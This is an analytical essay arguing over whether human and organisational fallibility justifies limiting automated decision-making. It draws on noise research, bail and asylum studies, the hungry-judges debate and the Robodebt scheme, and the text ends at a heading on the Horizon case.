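# Human and organisational fallibility as a reason to limit automated decision-making

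## The argument from fallibility and its terms

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to decide cases about people, such as who receives a welfare benefit or which defendants are released before trial. The system may follow written rules or patterns learned from past cases. A person may confirm the result before it takes effect, or it may take effect without review. People have long disagreed about how far organisations should use such systems. Both sides accept that people make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, and much of the dispute is about what follows from this.

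Some writers infer from human fallibility that machines should take over. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) list the failings of public officials: poor memory, fatigue, cognitive biases and racial prejudice in individuals, and groupthink and free riding in groups. They conclude that human decisions will in some cases prove far more problematic than digital ones. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), published on the Blog of the APA, a philosophers' site, applies similar reasoning to bail. It argues that an algorithm outperformed judges because it was less biased and had none of the scatter of human judgements.

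The other camp points out that fallible people also design, buy, run and check the machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that a designer may see human operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them. But the designer's own errors can be a major source of trouble, and the operators still have to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. On this view, human fallibility is a reason to limit automation.

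The camps are closer than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mostly about the conditions under which decisions should be automated. Coglianese and Lai want officials to proceed case by case and look for a demonstrable improvement on current practice. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sharply criticises the usual safeguards but rejects a general ban.

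The research began with control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge wrote about operators who had to take over when conditions became abnormal, mainly in process plants but also on the flight deck. Governments later began using algorithms in courts and welfare offices, and Green's examples include judges who consult risk scores before trial and agencies that compute eligibility for benefits. Diagnostic aids have raised similar problems in medicine. The newest cases involve language models and AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as browsing the web or running code for a user. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence has accumulated that people who work with generative AI show automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants.

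### The argument in six steps

The case for limits can be set out like this:

1. Individuals err systematically.
2. Organisations add errors of their own.
3. Both kinds of error enter the systems that people and organisations build.
4. Automation changes where errors fall and who sees them.
5. The people whose job is to catch the system's errors are unreliable at it.
6. Automated decisions therefore need limits that do not depend on one attentive person.

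Steps 1 to 5 are empirical. Evidence could count against any of them, and they do not all stand on equally firm ground.

Step 1 is probably the safest. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his six-decade career studying how judgement goes wrong, according to Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*.

Much of the evidence for step 2 comes from case histories. One of the best known is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, recounts the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but internal targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed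 notices without proper review. A case like this proves that an organisation can produce errors that no employee intended, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens.

Even supporters of automation accept step 3. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, thinks well-constructed algorithms hold great promise for public agencies, but he accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs or the outcome it has to predict reflect discrimination. A system that predicts arrests, for instance, will carry over whatever makes the police quicker to arrest some people than others. It is harder to say how large such inherited errors are. Bainbridge complained in 1983 that people who had collected figures on designer error were reluctant to publish them, because some types of error are reported more readily than others and the origin of an error is often disputed.

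Step 4 is that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Some operator errors become design errors, which are harder to detect and fix, according to *ACME*, from the computing association USENIX. Automation also introduces new errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that self-driving features might prevent some accidents caused by distracted drivers but lead to others in which drivers trust the autopilot too much.

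Green addresses step 5 by comparing what 41 policy documents expect of people with the research on how people use algorithms. The documents all require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and 23 of them are proposed or enacted legislation. He reports that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot reliably do any of the jobs the policies give them. Bainbridge had earlier identified a possible reason. A plant installs a control system because the system does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the system is doing it well. Her reasoning is strongest where the machine is the better judge. Where an organisation automated to save money, its staff may be able to spot a bad decision but lack the time.

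The argument depends most on steps 4 and 5. Someone who accepts only the first three can still favour automation, since a system that inherits half of its makers' errors is an improvement on them. Coglianese and Lai ask whether the human process or the digital one will work better, and steps 1 to 3 do not show which. Step 4 complicates the comparison, because a count of errors leaves out who bears them and whether anyone notices. Step 5 removes the usual reassurance that a person will catch the system's errors.

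Step 6 is a judgement of value. A reader could accept all five earlier steps and still reject a limit because the automated process makes fewer mistakes overall. Justifying a limit requires deciding how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a long wait, whether a thousand identical mistakes are worse than a thousand scattered ones, and whether an agency owes each person a decision-maker who can consider her particular circumstances. Green traces the last question to an old dilemma in courts and welfare offices. Fixed rules help officials treat everyone alike, while discretion lets them respond to individual circumstances, and no objective formula settles how much of each to have.

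Step 6 also includes the empirical claim that some other kind of limit would work better than the attentive person. Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. Reviewers are fallible too, so any advantage of institutional oversight has to come from their working conditions. Reviewers can take weeks and look at evidence from thousands of cases, while a clerk has one file and a few minutes.

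### A benefits agency, and degrees of automation

In an invented example, an agency decides 10,000 claims a year for an income-related benefit. At first, twenty caseworkers decide them by hand, about 500 each. Then the agency buys a system that reads each file and displays "grant" or "refuse", and a caseworker confirms the result before the letter goes out.

A misunderstanding of the rule on irregular earnings illustrates step 4 on a small scale. A caseworker who misunderstands the rule can get at most the 500 or so claims on her desk wrong, and the mistake may be noticed because her nineteen colleagues are deciding similar claims differently. If the person who specified the system misunderstands it, the mistake can affect every claim with irregular earnings among the 10,000, and it will look normal because all those claims are decided the same way.

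The agency could give the system more power than this, or less. Under full automation, the output takes effect with no person looking at the claim first. Under decision support, the system scores the claim or recommends an outcome, and a caseworker formally decides. Under review after the decision, the output takes effect at once and a person examines it later, perhaps because the claimant appeals or an auditor draws a sample. Later review can correct a wrong refusal, but by then the claimant may have gone two months without money. In the EDPS's example, a system picks out people for arrest. An officer who then looks at the case may release someone wrongly arrested, but the arrest has already happened. For this reason, the EDPS regards oversight before an output takes effect as the most consequential kind. Human oversight, in this sense, means that a person monitors a system's individual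 outputs and can change or stop them.

The agency's caseworkers nominally have decision support, but if a caseworker signs off a decision mainly because the system recommended it, the outcome is the same as under full automation. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and offers the Harm Assessment Risk Tool as an example. Police in Durham, England, adopted the tool in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but by the EDPS's account they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS gives no rate of agreement, and even a high rate would not show that officers were deferring to the tool, since officers who usually agree with a good tool may still be using their own judgement. Their decisions are more revealing in cases where the tool is wrong. The EDPS nonetheless holds that an organisation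 whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat that system as if it were fully automated.

Engineers have long used finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles at a distance. A recent scale for AI agents comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

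- As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent.
- As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent needs a green light in specified risky situations.
- As an observer, the user can only monitor.

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. This matters for step 6 because it means that nobody has to hand over more of the decision just because systems improve.

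### Bias, unfair bias and noise

There are several kinds of error, and automation affects them differently. Bias is error in the same direction across cases. If the agency's caseworkers tend to overestimate what claimants earn, they will refuse too many claims, and the agency as a whole will be biased towards refusal. Noise is unwanted variation among judgements that ought to be the same. Kahneman told Nesterak that bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability.

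Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, in *Noise*, describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm. Employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but the two offices gave very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. The benefits agency could run the same test deliberately by giving one file to all twenty caseworkers. If twelve grant the claim and eight refuse it, the agency can tell that it has a noise problem without knowing which answer is right. It cannot attribute any single refusal to noise, because noise shows up only across a set of judgements.

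Whether a difference in judgement counts as bias or noise can depend on whose judgements one pools. The Los Angeles Review of Books, in its review of the book *Noise*, illustrates bias with a judge who grants parole in 5 percent of cases while another grants it in 95 percent of the same cases. "Bias" is a fair word for either judge alone, since each leans one way, but for a prisoner who does not know which judge she will get, the gap between them is noise in the court.

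The same review also counts discrimination by race or gender as bias. A separate term, unfair bias, is clearer for errors that burden one group. Either kind of bias can occur without the other. An agency that is slightly too harsh on everybody is biased without singling anyone out. If an agency is too harsh on people with irregular earnings and too generous to people on salaries, its errors may cancel out on average, and its annual figures may look unbiased even though the errors burden people with irregular earnings.

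A system that applies fixed rules gives the same file the same answer every time, so it removes noise between caseworkers. This gain in equal treatment is the strongest point in Sunstein's favour. Fixed rules do not in themselves reduce bias. If the system carries over the caseworkers' tendency to overestimate earnings, claimants lose the chance of being assessed by a lenient caseworker.

The definition of noise also includes the word "unwanted", which presupposes that someone knows which differences should not be there. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the study of people at work tends to treat human variability as a liability to eliminate or control, when it is an indispensable asset that most of the field's own solutions rely on. In the benefits agency, a caseworker who notices a hardship that the form has no box for may grant a claim her colleagues would refuse, and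 a table of outcomes would not distinguish her decision from a careless one.

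## How individual judgement errs, and the case for automating it

A formula can be more biased than the experts it replaces and still make smaller errors on average, because it has no noise. This is the main argument for automation, and it follows from a little algebra.

Suppose several people estimate the same quantity. Call each person's estimate minus the right value her error, and call the average of those errors the bias, *b*. Each error then equals *b* + *d*, where *d* is the distance between that person's error and the average. Its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Now average the squares over everybody. The *d*'s average to zero, because they are distances from an average, so the middle term disappears. What remains is *b*² plus the average of *d*², which statisticians call the variance. If noise is the square root of the variance, then:

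mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a claimant at the benefits agency earns 100 a week, and four caseworkers put her earnings at 80, 100, 120 and 140. Their errors are −20, 0, 20 and 40, so the average error, or bias, is 10. The squared errors are 400, 0, 400 and 1,600, which average 600. The square of the bias accounts for 100 of this, and noise for the other 500. A formula that always puts such a claimant at 120 has twice the bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is only 400.

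| | Estimates | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four caseworkers, one per file | 80, 100, 120, 140 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Formula | 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Average of the four caseworkers | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last row shows that automation is only one way to remove noise. If all four caseworkers estimated every file and the agency took the average, the scatter would cancel and only the bias would remain. But the agency would be paying four people to do one person's job, which is presumably why most organisations give each file to one person and accept the noise.

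The formula's advantage over single caseworkers also depends on squaring the errors, which makes large mistakes count for much more than small ones. The caseworker who guessed 140 contributes two-thirds of the group's total squared error. Without squaring, the caseworkers and the formula both have an average error of 20.

The formula also errs in the same direction every time. If the agency refuses anyone who earns more than 110, two of the four caseworkers would wrongly refuse this claimant, while the formula would wrongly refuse everyone in her position. The formula would therefore make twice as many wrong decisions, even though its squared error is smaller.

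### How much experts disagree

The more noise there is in experts' judgements, the more bias a formula can have and still be more accurate than they are. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein argue in *Noise* that organisations have far more noise than their managers think. Part of their evidence is a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same case separately.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes how an insurance company measured disagreement among its underwriters. The company wrote realistic, routine cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and about 50 underwriters each set a premium for them. The measure of disagreement was the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. If one underwriter quotes $8,000 and another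 $14,000, the difference is $6,000 and the average is $11,000, so they disagree by about 55 percent.

That was the median for the company's underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43 percent. Asked how much variation they expected among experts, 828 senior executives gave a median answer of 10 percent, which would mean quotes of roughly $9,500 and $10,500.

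A noise audit cannot detect bias, however. If every underwriter charged double the proper premium, the company would pass with a perfect score.

Some of the noise comes from people who are generally stricter or more generous than others. Econlib's review of the book quotes the authors' view that more of it comes from interactions, such as how a particular judge treats a particular kind of defendant. This "pattern noise", as they call it, is harder to manage than general strictness, because a supervisor can tell a harsh judge to ease off but may not notice that she is harsh only with young repeat offenders.

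Asylum judges cannot all hear the same case, so the best way to compare them is to assign cases at random, as the research group TRAC explains in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*. If a court does this and each judge hears enough cases, every judge gets an equivalent mix, so differences in their grant rates cannot come from the merits of the cases.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this logic to some 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. Courts distribute these cases to even out the workload, without regard to their merits. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5 percent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another in the same building. Grant rates also varied widely among the asylum officers who see many claims first. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged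 from zero to 68 percent, and one officer decided 273 Chinese cases without granting any. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* reports that the chance of asylum in the San Francisco and Newark courts ranges from 3 to 90 percent, depending on the judge.

These are the most troubling numbers in the case against unaided human judgement, since a wrong refusal can lead to an applicant's death, but they do not quite make a case for automation. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found offices where officers largely agreed. In the most consistent office, only 2 percent of officers had a grant rate more than 50 percent above or below the office average, compared with 51 percent in the least consistent. Two other offices granted asylum at similar overall rates, 35 and 38 percent, but one had about six times the other's share of outlying officers. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues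 think training, supervision and quality checks could explain why the better offices were consistent, and they recommend more training and stronger appeals.

An asylum agency rarely learns whether an applicant it sent home was persecuted, or whether one it accepted would have been safe. A system trained on past decisions could reproduce the judges' average and remove the variation between them, but it would be hard to check whether that average was right.

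### The hungry judges

Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that noise also arises within one person, when somebody sees the same problem twice and answers differently. Advocates of automated decision aids often cite the most famous evidence of this kind, which concerns parole hearings in Israel, but it is much weaker than its fame suggests.

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days. Each judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes a case, and stopped for a mid-morning snack and for lunch. About 65 percent of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of a session. The share fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easier option of refusing.

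This reading requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits, as Danziger and colleagues argued it was. The order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The pattern also persisted when they controlled for the prisoner's record, the severity of the offence and the availability of a rehabilitation programme.

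Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this the same year, after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They reported that boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last within each session. Unrepresented prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with counsel. A session could therefore end in refusals even if the judge was as fresh as at the start. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for representation. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline stayed as large.

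Glöckner also offered an explanation that works even if the cases arrive in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for refusals. He simulated a judge who makes no errors and never tires, but who will not start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, 46 percent of the cases that would end in refusal would still fit, but only 12 percent of those that would end in approval, so more of the favourable cases wait until after the break. In the simulation, the share of favourable rulings fell about as steeply during a session as it did in the real data, then jumped at the start of the next.

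The simulation proves only that judges who did not tire could have produced the pattern. It assumes that a judge can roughly guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. When Glöckner removed that assumption, the effect disappeared. A decline reappeared when he dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as in the original study's graph, and allowed each ruling to correlate slightly with the one before.

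He also doubted the result because the reported drop is enormous by the standards of psychology, yet when 23 laboratories tried to replicate the underlying fatigue effect with 2,142 participants, they found almost no effect.

Later studies of other courts offer little support for the theory. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, release rates did not change after judges had a meal break, and any effect of fatigue was small. *A computational and robustness reproduction of Ramadan* uses the original data to confirm the main result of a study of judges who fast during Ramadan, which was that each additional hour of fasting raised acquittal rates by about 10 percent. The theory predicts the opposite, though Ramadan may affect judges in ways unrelated to hunger.

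The case for automation is only slightly weaker without the hunger anecdote, because the asylum and insurance figures do not depend on whether hunger affected decisions.

### Formulas against clinicians

Even when experts disagree, a formula may not be more accurate than they are. To find out, researchers have to give both the same information and compare their predictions with what happened. The psychologist Paul Meehl set out this comparison in a 1954 book, and psychologists have run versions of it since.

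Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two methods of prediction by how they combine information. In the clinical method, a person thinks the evidence over informally, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the answer. They reviewed 136 studies covering a wide range of predictions and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior, which means the experts sometimes did as well.

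Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of this literature in 2000. Kuncel (2013) draws two findings from that review and several others: the kind of equation matters less than whether an equation or a person combines the data, and people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a final decision. This is a narrower claim than "machines judge better", since a caseworker could still interview the claimant, notice that she cannot read the form and record what she says before a formula weighs the results.

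*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a classic example from graduate admissions. Professors read each applicant's file, gave an overall rating from 1 to 6, and admitted those with the highest averages. One professor tried a simpler method, putting each applicant's grades, test scores and the rigour of her previous university on a common scale and adding them up. His sum predicted students' first-year performance better than the professors' ratings did.

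But the comparison was probably a little unfair to the professors. Only admitted students had first-year results to measure, and they had been admitted because the professors rated them highly. Ratings vary less among students selected on them than among all applicants, so they look like a weaker predictor than they would across the whole applicant pool.

Other experiments may be biased against the formula. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports the objection that some studies improve human predictions by giving people cleaner information than a real judge gets. Judges typically work from police reports, victims' statements and unstructured clinical assessments.

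### The New York bail study

As the admissions example shows, the main difficulty in comparing people with algorithms is that past human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. Kleinberg and four co-authors addressed this difficulty in what may be the best single piece of evidence for automation.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies bail because the task is unusually well defined. A US judge must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law the decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. The data covered more than 500,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013 (Bureau of Justice Assistance, *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*). For defendants who were released, the data showed whether they missed a court date or were arrested again before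 trial. The algorithm combined many decision trees, each of which sorts defendants by a series of questions, and used only information available to the judge at the hearing.

The researchers then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest. The policy could cut crime by up to 24.8 percent without changing the share of defendants in jail, or cut the jail population by 42.0 percent without increasing crime. The study measured crime primarily as failure to appear in court, as *Man and machine* notes. The policy also significantly reduced the percentage of African Americans and Hispanics in jail, and the researchers found similar results in a national dataset.

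The study also suggests why the judges did worse. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. *Man and machine* reports that following this imitation would have reduced crime more than following the judges. The imitation keeps whatever the judges have in common, including their shared biases, and drops much of what varies from hearing to hearing. If that variation had consisted mainly of shrewd responses to individual defendants, dropping it should have made the decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise as signal, which makes the study a real example of the algebra at the start of this section.

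All these gains are simulated, and simulating them requires some knowledge of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because outcomes ("labels") exist only for the cases that earlier decision-makers selected.

A simple remedy is to assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with a similar file, but the judge may have seen things in court that the file leaves out, such as a threat to a witness or the absence of family to vouch for him. If judges use such clues well, the people they jail are more dangerous than their files suggest, and an algorithm that releases them will cause more crime than the simulation predicts.

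The researchers dealt with this partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose two judges each handle 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. If the algorithm jailed the ten it ranked as riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, 80 people would remain free, the same number as under the strict judge. The outcomes for all 80 are known because the lenient judge did release them, so the researchers can count missed court dates in both groups without guessing what anyone would have done.

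According to *Man and machine*, the additional people that New York's stricter judges jailed came from across the range of predicted risk, when they should have come mostly from the top.

This is good evidence on whether an algorithm could better choose whom else to jail, but weaker evidence on whom to release, because both headline figures require releasing some people whom judges had jailed, and their behaviour can only be estimated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) identifies the hardest cases, in which every decision-maker would do the same thing. For example, some offenders may not be eligible for bail, so there are no outcomes to learn from even in the most lenient judge's cases.

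Research since then has refined the methods, but they still require assumptions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that every method for filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem for newer AI systems, where the data for testing them come from the decision process they are supposed to improve. He mentions healthcare and financial services as well as courts. A bank, for example, does not learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

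A good research algorithm also doesn't guarantee that the tool a court uses will be as good. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges working alone with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score used in US courts. Judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go home on a signed promise to return. In 20.7 percent of cases, the judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail. The reverse happened in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

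A court that simply obeyed this score would therefore have demanded cash more often, while the New York simulation offered fewer people in jail. Which side was right in the disputed cases is hard to say, again because nobody saw what the defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The comparison also leaves out the other decisions that judges make in these cases. (Judges who see a score before they decide are a separate matter, since they can ignore it.)

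Despite these objections, part of the case for automation still stands, and its opponents have to answer it. Experts given the same facts disagree far more than their employers expect. Simple formulas match or beat experts at many kinds of prediction, and in New York the judges' inconsistency appears to be a large part of the reason. Where the outcome can be measured and there are many similar cases, an organisation that relies on individual judgement probably accepts more error on average than it needs to.

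But error here is always measured against a chosen target. The New York algorithm predicted missed court dates and new arrests. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may also care about other things, such as racial inequity or violent crime specifically, and they checked that their simulated policy did not make either worse. A judge may also care about things the data do not contain. If she releases a father despite a fair chance that he will miss his hearing, because nobody else can look after his children, and he does miss it, the comparison counts her decision as a mistake. Whether it was a mistake depends on what bail decisions are for, which predictive accuracy cannot settle.

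## How organisations err when they adopt and run automated systems

An organisation that automates a decision has to say what the decision is for, or at least choose something a computer can count. It also has to specify the system, set the staff's workload and decide how to handle complaints. Competent people can do all of these jobs and still produce a bad result together. Sociologists and political scientists have described several ways this happens, mostly from cases that did not involve algorithms.

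### How competent people make bad decisions together

Suppose the benefits agency tells its caseworkers to close twelve claims a week instead of ten, so that people get their money sooner. One file lacks a payslip. The caseworker can spend a morning chasing the employer for it or take ten minutes to refuse the claim for missing evidence, and either way she closes one claim. Refusals will probably rise while the weekly figures improve, even though nobody at the agency has decided to refuse more people. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of change as a displacement of goals, in which a rule adopted as a means becomes an end in itself.

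The caseworkers may well notice, but the director will hear about it only if the managers in between pass it on. If a complaint has to get past four managers and each forwards 70 percent of what she receives, only 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, of complaints reach the top. The managers need not be hiding anything, since each may drop only the complaints that look least serious from her desk. (Real warnings are less random than this, and a well-documented one will usually get further.)

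The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He reported that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones.

Challenger is also the standard example of how small departures from procedure become normal. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets failed on a cold morning. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how the engineers had investigated the damage, found what looked like a safety margin and judged the risk acceptable. Because the shuttle returned safely, the same damage on the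 next flight fell within their experience, and slightly worse damage was only a small step beyond it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules under pressure, but concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but their evidence on temperature looked inconclusive because they had considered only the flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission added the undamaged flights and found a clear pattern. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The engineers could have made this comparison themselves, but none of them did in the hours before the launch.

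After a failure like this, it is hard to say who was responsible. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. If the benefits agency's system misapplies the rule on irregular earnings, the supplier can say it built what the agency specified. The official who wrote the specification relied on the policy team, the policy team never saw the code, and the caseworker confirmed what the screen showed, as her manager had told her to. Thompson thought an official can still be to blame for a harm she could not have caused alone, if she contributed to it and had no good excuse, such as ignorance that was not her fault.

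### Robodebt

Most of these mechanisms were at work in Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, but so was deliberate deception, which they leave out. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings while claiming. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which summarises the findings of an earlier royal commission, sets out the method:

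1. The department took a recipient's pay for the whole tax year from tax records.
2. It divided that pay equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared each fortnight's share with what the recipient had reported for that fortnight.
4. Where the share was larger, it invited the recipient to show that she had not under-reported.
5. If she could not, it demanded repayment of the benefit she had supposedly not been entitled to.

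A woman might earn A$13,000 between July and December, lose her job, and claim a benefit from January to June, when she earns and reports no income. Both periods fall in the same Australian tax year, which starts in July.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| On benefit | No | Yes |
| Pay reported to the department | None required | A$0 |
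| Averaged pay (A$13,000 ÷ 26) | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent unreported pay | None | A$500 |

She appears to have concealed A$6,500 in pay over her 13 fortnights on benefit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of pay above A$100 a fortnight. She would then appear to have been overpaid A$200 a fortnight, and the department would demand A$2,600 from her although she owes nothing.

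The method could produce the right answer for someone with steady pay. According to the royal commission's report, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the department often averaged income over whatever employment period the employer had given. If the employer said July to December, the calculation would put A$1,000 in each of the right fortnights and nothing in the others. Correct dates would not help a casual worker whose shifts varied, because anyone with uneven pay earns less than her average in some fortnights. If she is on benefit in those fortnights and reports her pay honestly, she appears to have under-reported it.

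Many people on benefits have unstable earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that stable pay is unlikely for people who do not work standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Officials had previously caught some of these errors when they reviewed files by hand, about 20,000 a year according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that quotes the commission's report. An officer who saw A$13,000 in the tax records and nothing in the benefit file could ask the employer when the woman had worked. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the dates and enter them online, sometimes for jobs as far back as 2010. If she had moved house and never saw the letter, or no longer had her payslips, the department treated the average as her income. The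 department also sent letters without a contact number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Officials had doubts about whether the scheme was lawful before it began. Social security law required Human Services to use a person's actual earnings in the relevant period. In November 2014, lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for that law, advised that averaging did not comply with it. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the royal commission found no evidence that Human Services received this advice at the time. Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful, according to the broadcaster SBS. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, said at a hearing that one department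 had asked for advice without getting it, while the other had advice that it did not hand over.

The documents that went to ministers suggest that the bad news was deliberately withheld. In March 2015, a Cabinet committee approved the scheme as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior manager at Human Services had intentionally misled officials in the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

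By the end of 2016, the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and Human Services paused it in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in April that it met legal requirements, and the scheme then resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It cleared the other four people the royal commission had referred to it.

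An outside reviewer with legal expertise and weeks to spend therefore approved an unlawful scheme, partly because the reviewer depended on the agency under review for information. This is a serious problem for anyone who would replace the attentive clerk with institutional oversight. To remedy it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) proposed a statutory duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and a log of communications during investigations.

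Tribunals, which hear appeals from benefit recipients, did better. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that first-tier tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that someone identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officers, and that in-house lawyers finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not. Both recommendations address the fact that a written warning can exist for years without anyone having to act on it.

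The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, shortly after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. The Prime Minister of Australia's press release, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, but it came from a government whose political opponents had run the scheme. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement with victims in 2021, he found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

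A supporter of automation can fairly reply that Robodebt used a bad formula, and that a system with each fortnight's actual pay would have got the woman's case right. Even a bad formula might have done little harm if staff had used it only to choose which files to examine. The department instead used the data it already had and left recipients to correct the result. The preface to the royal commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), blames a rushed implementation, little thought for recipients and public servants' eagerness to deliver the savings that ministers wanted. A savings target would also have made the error hard to see, because payments on false debts count towards it as much as payments on real ones.

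### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

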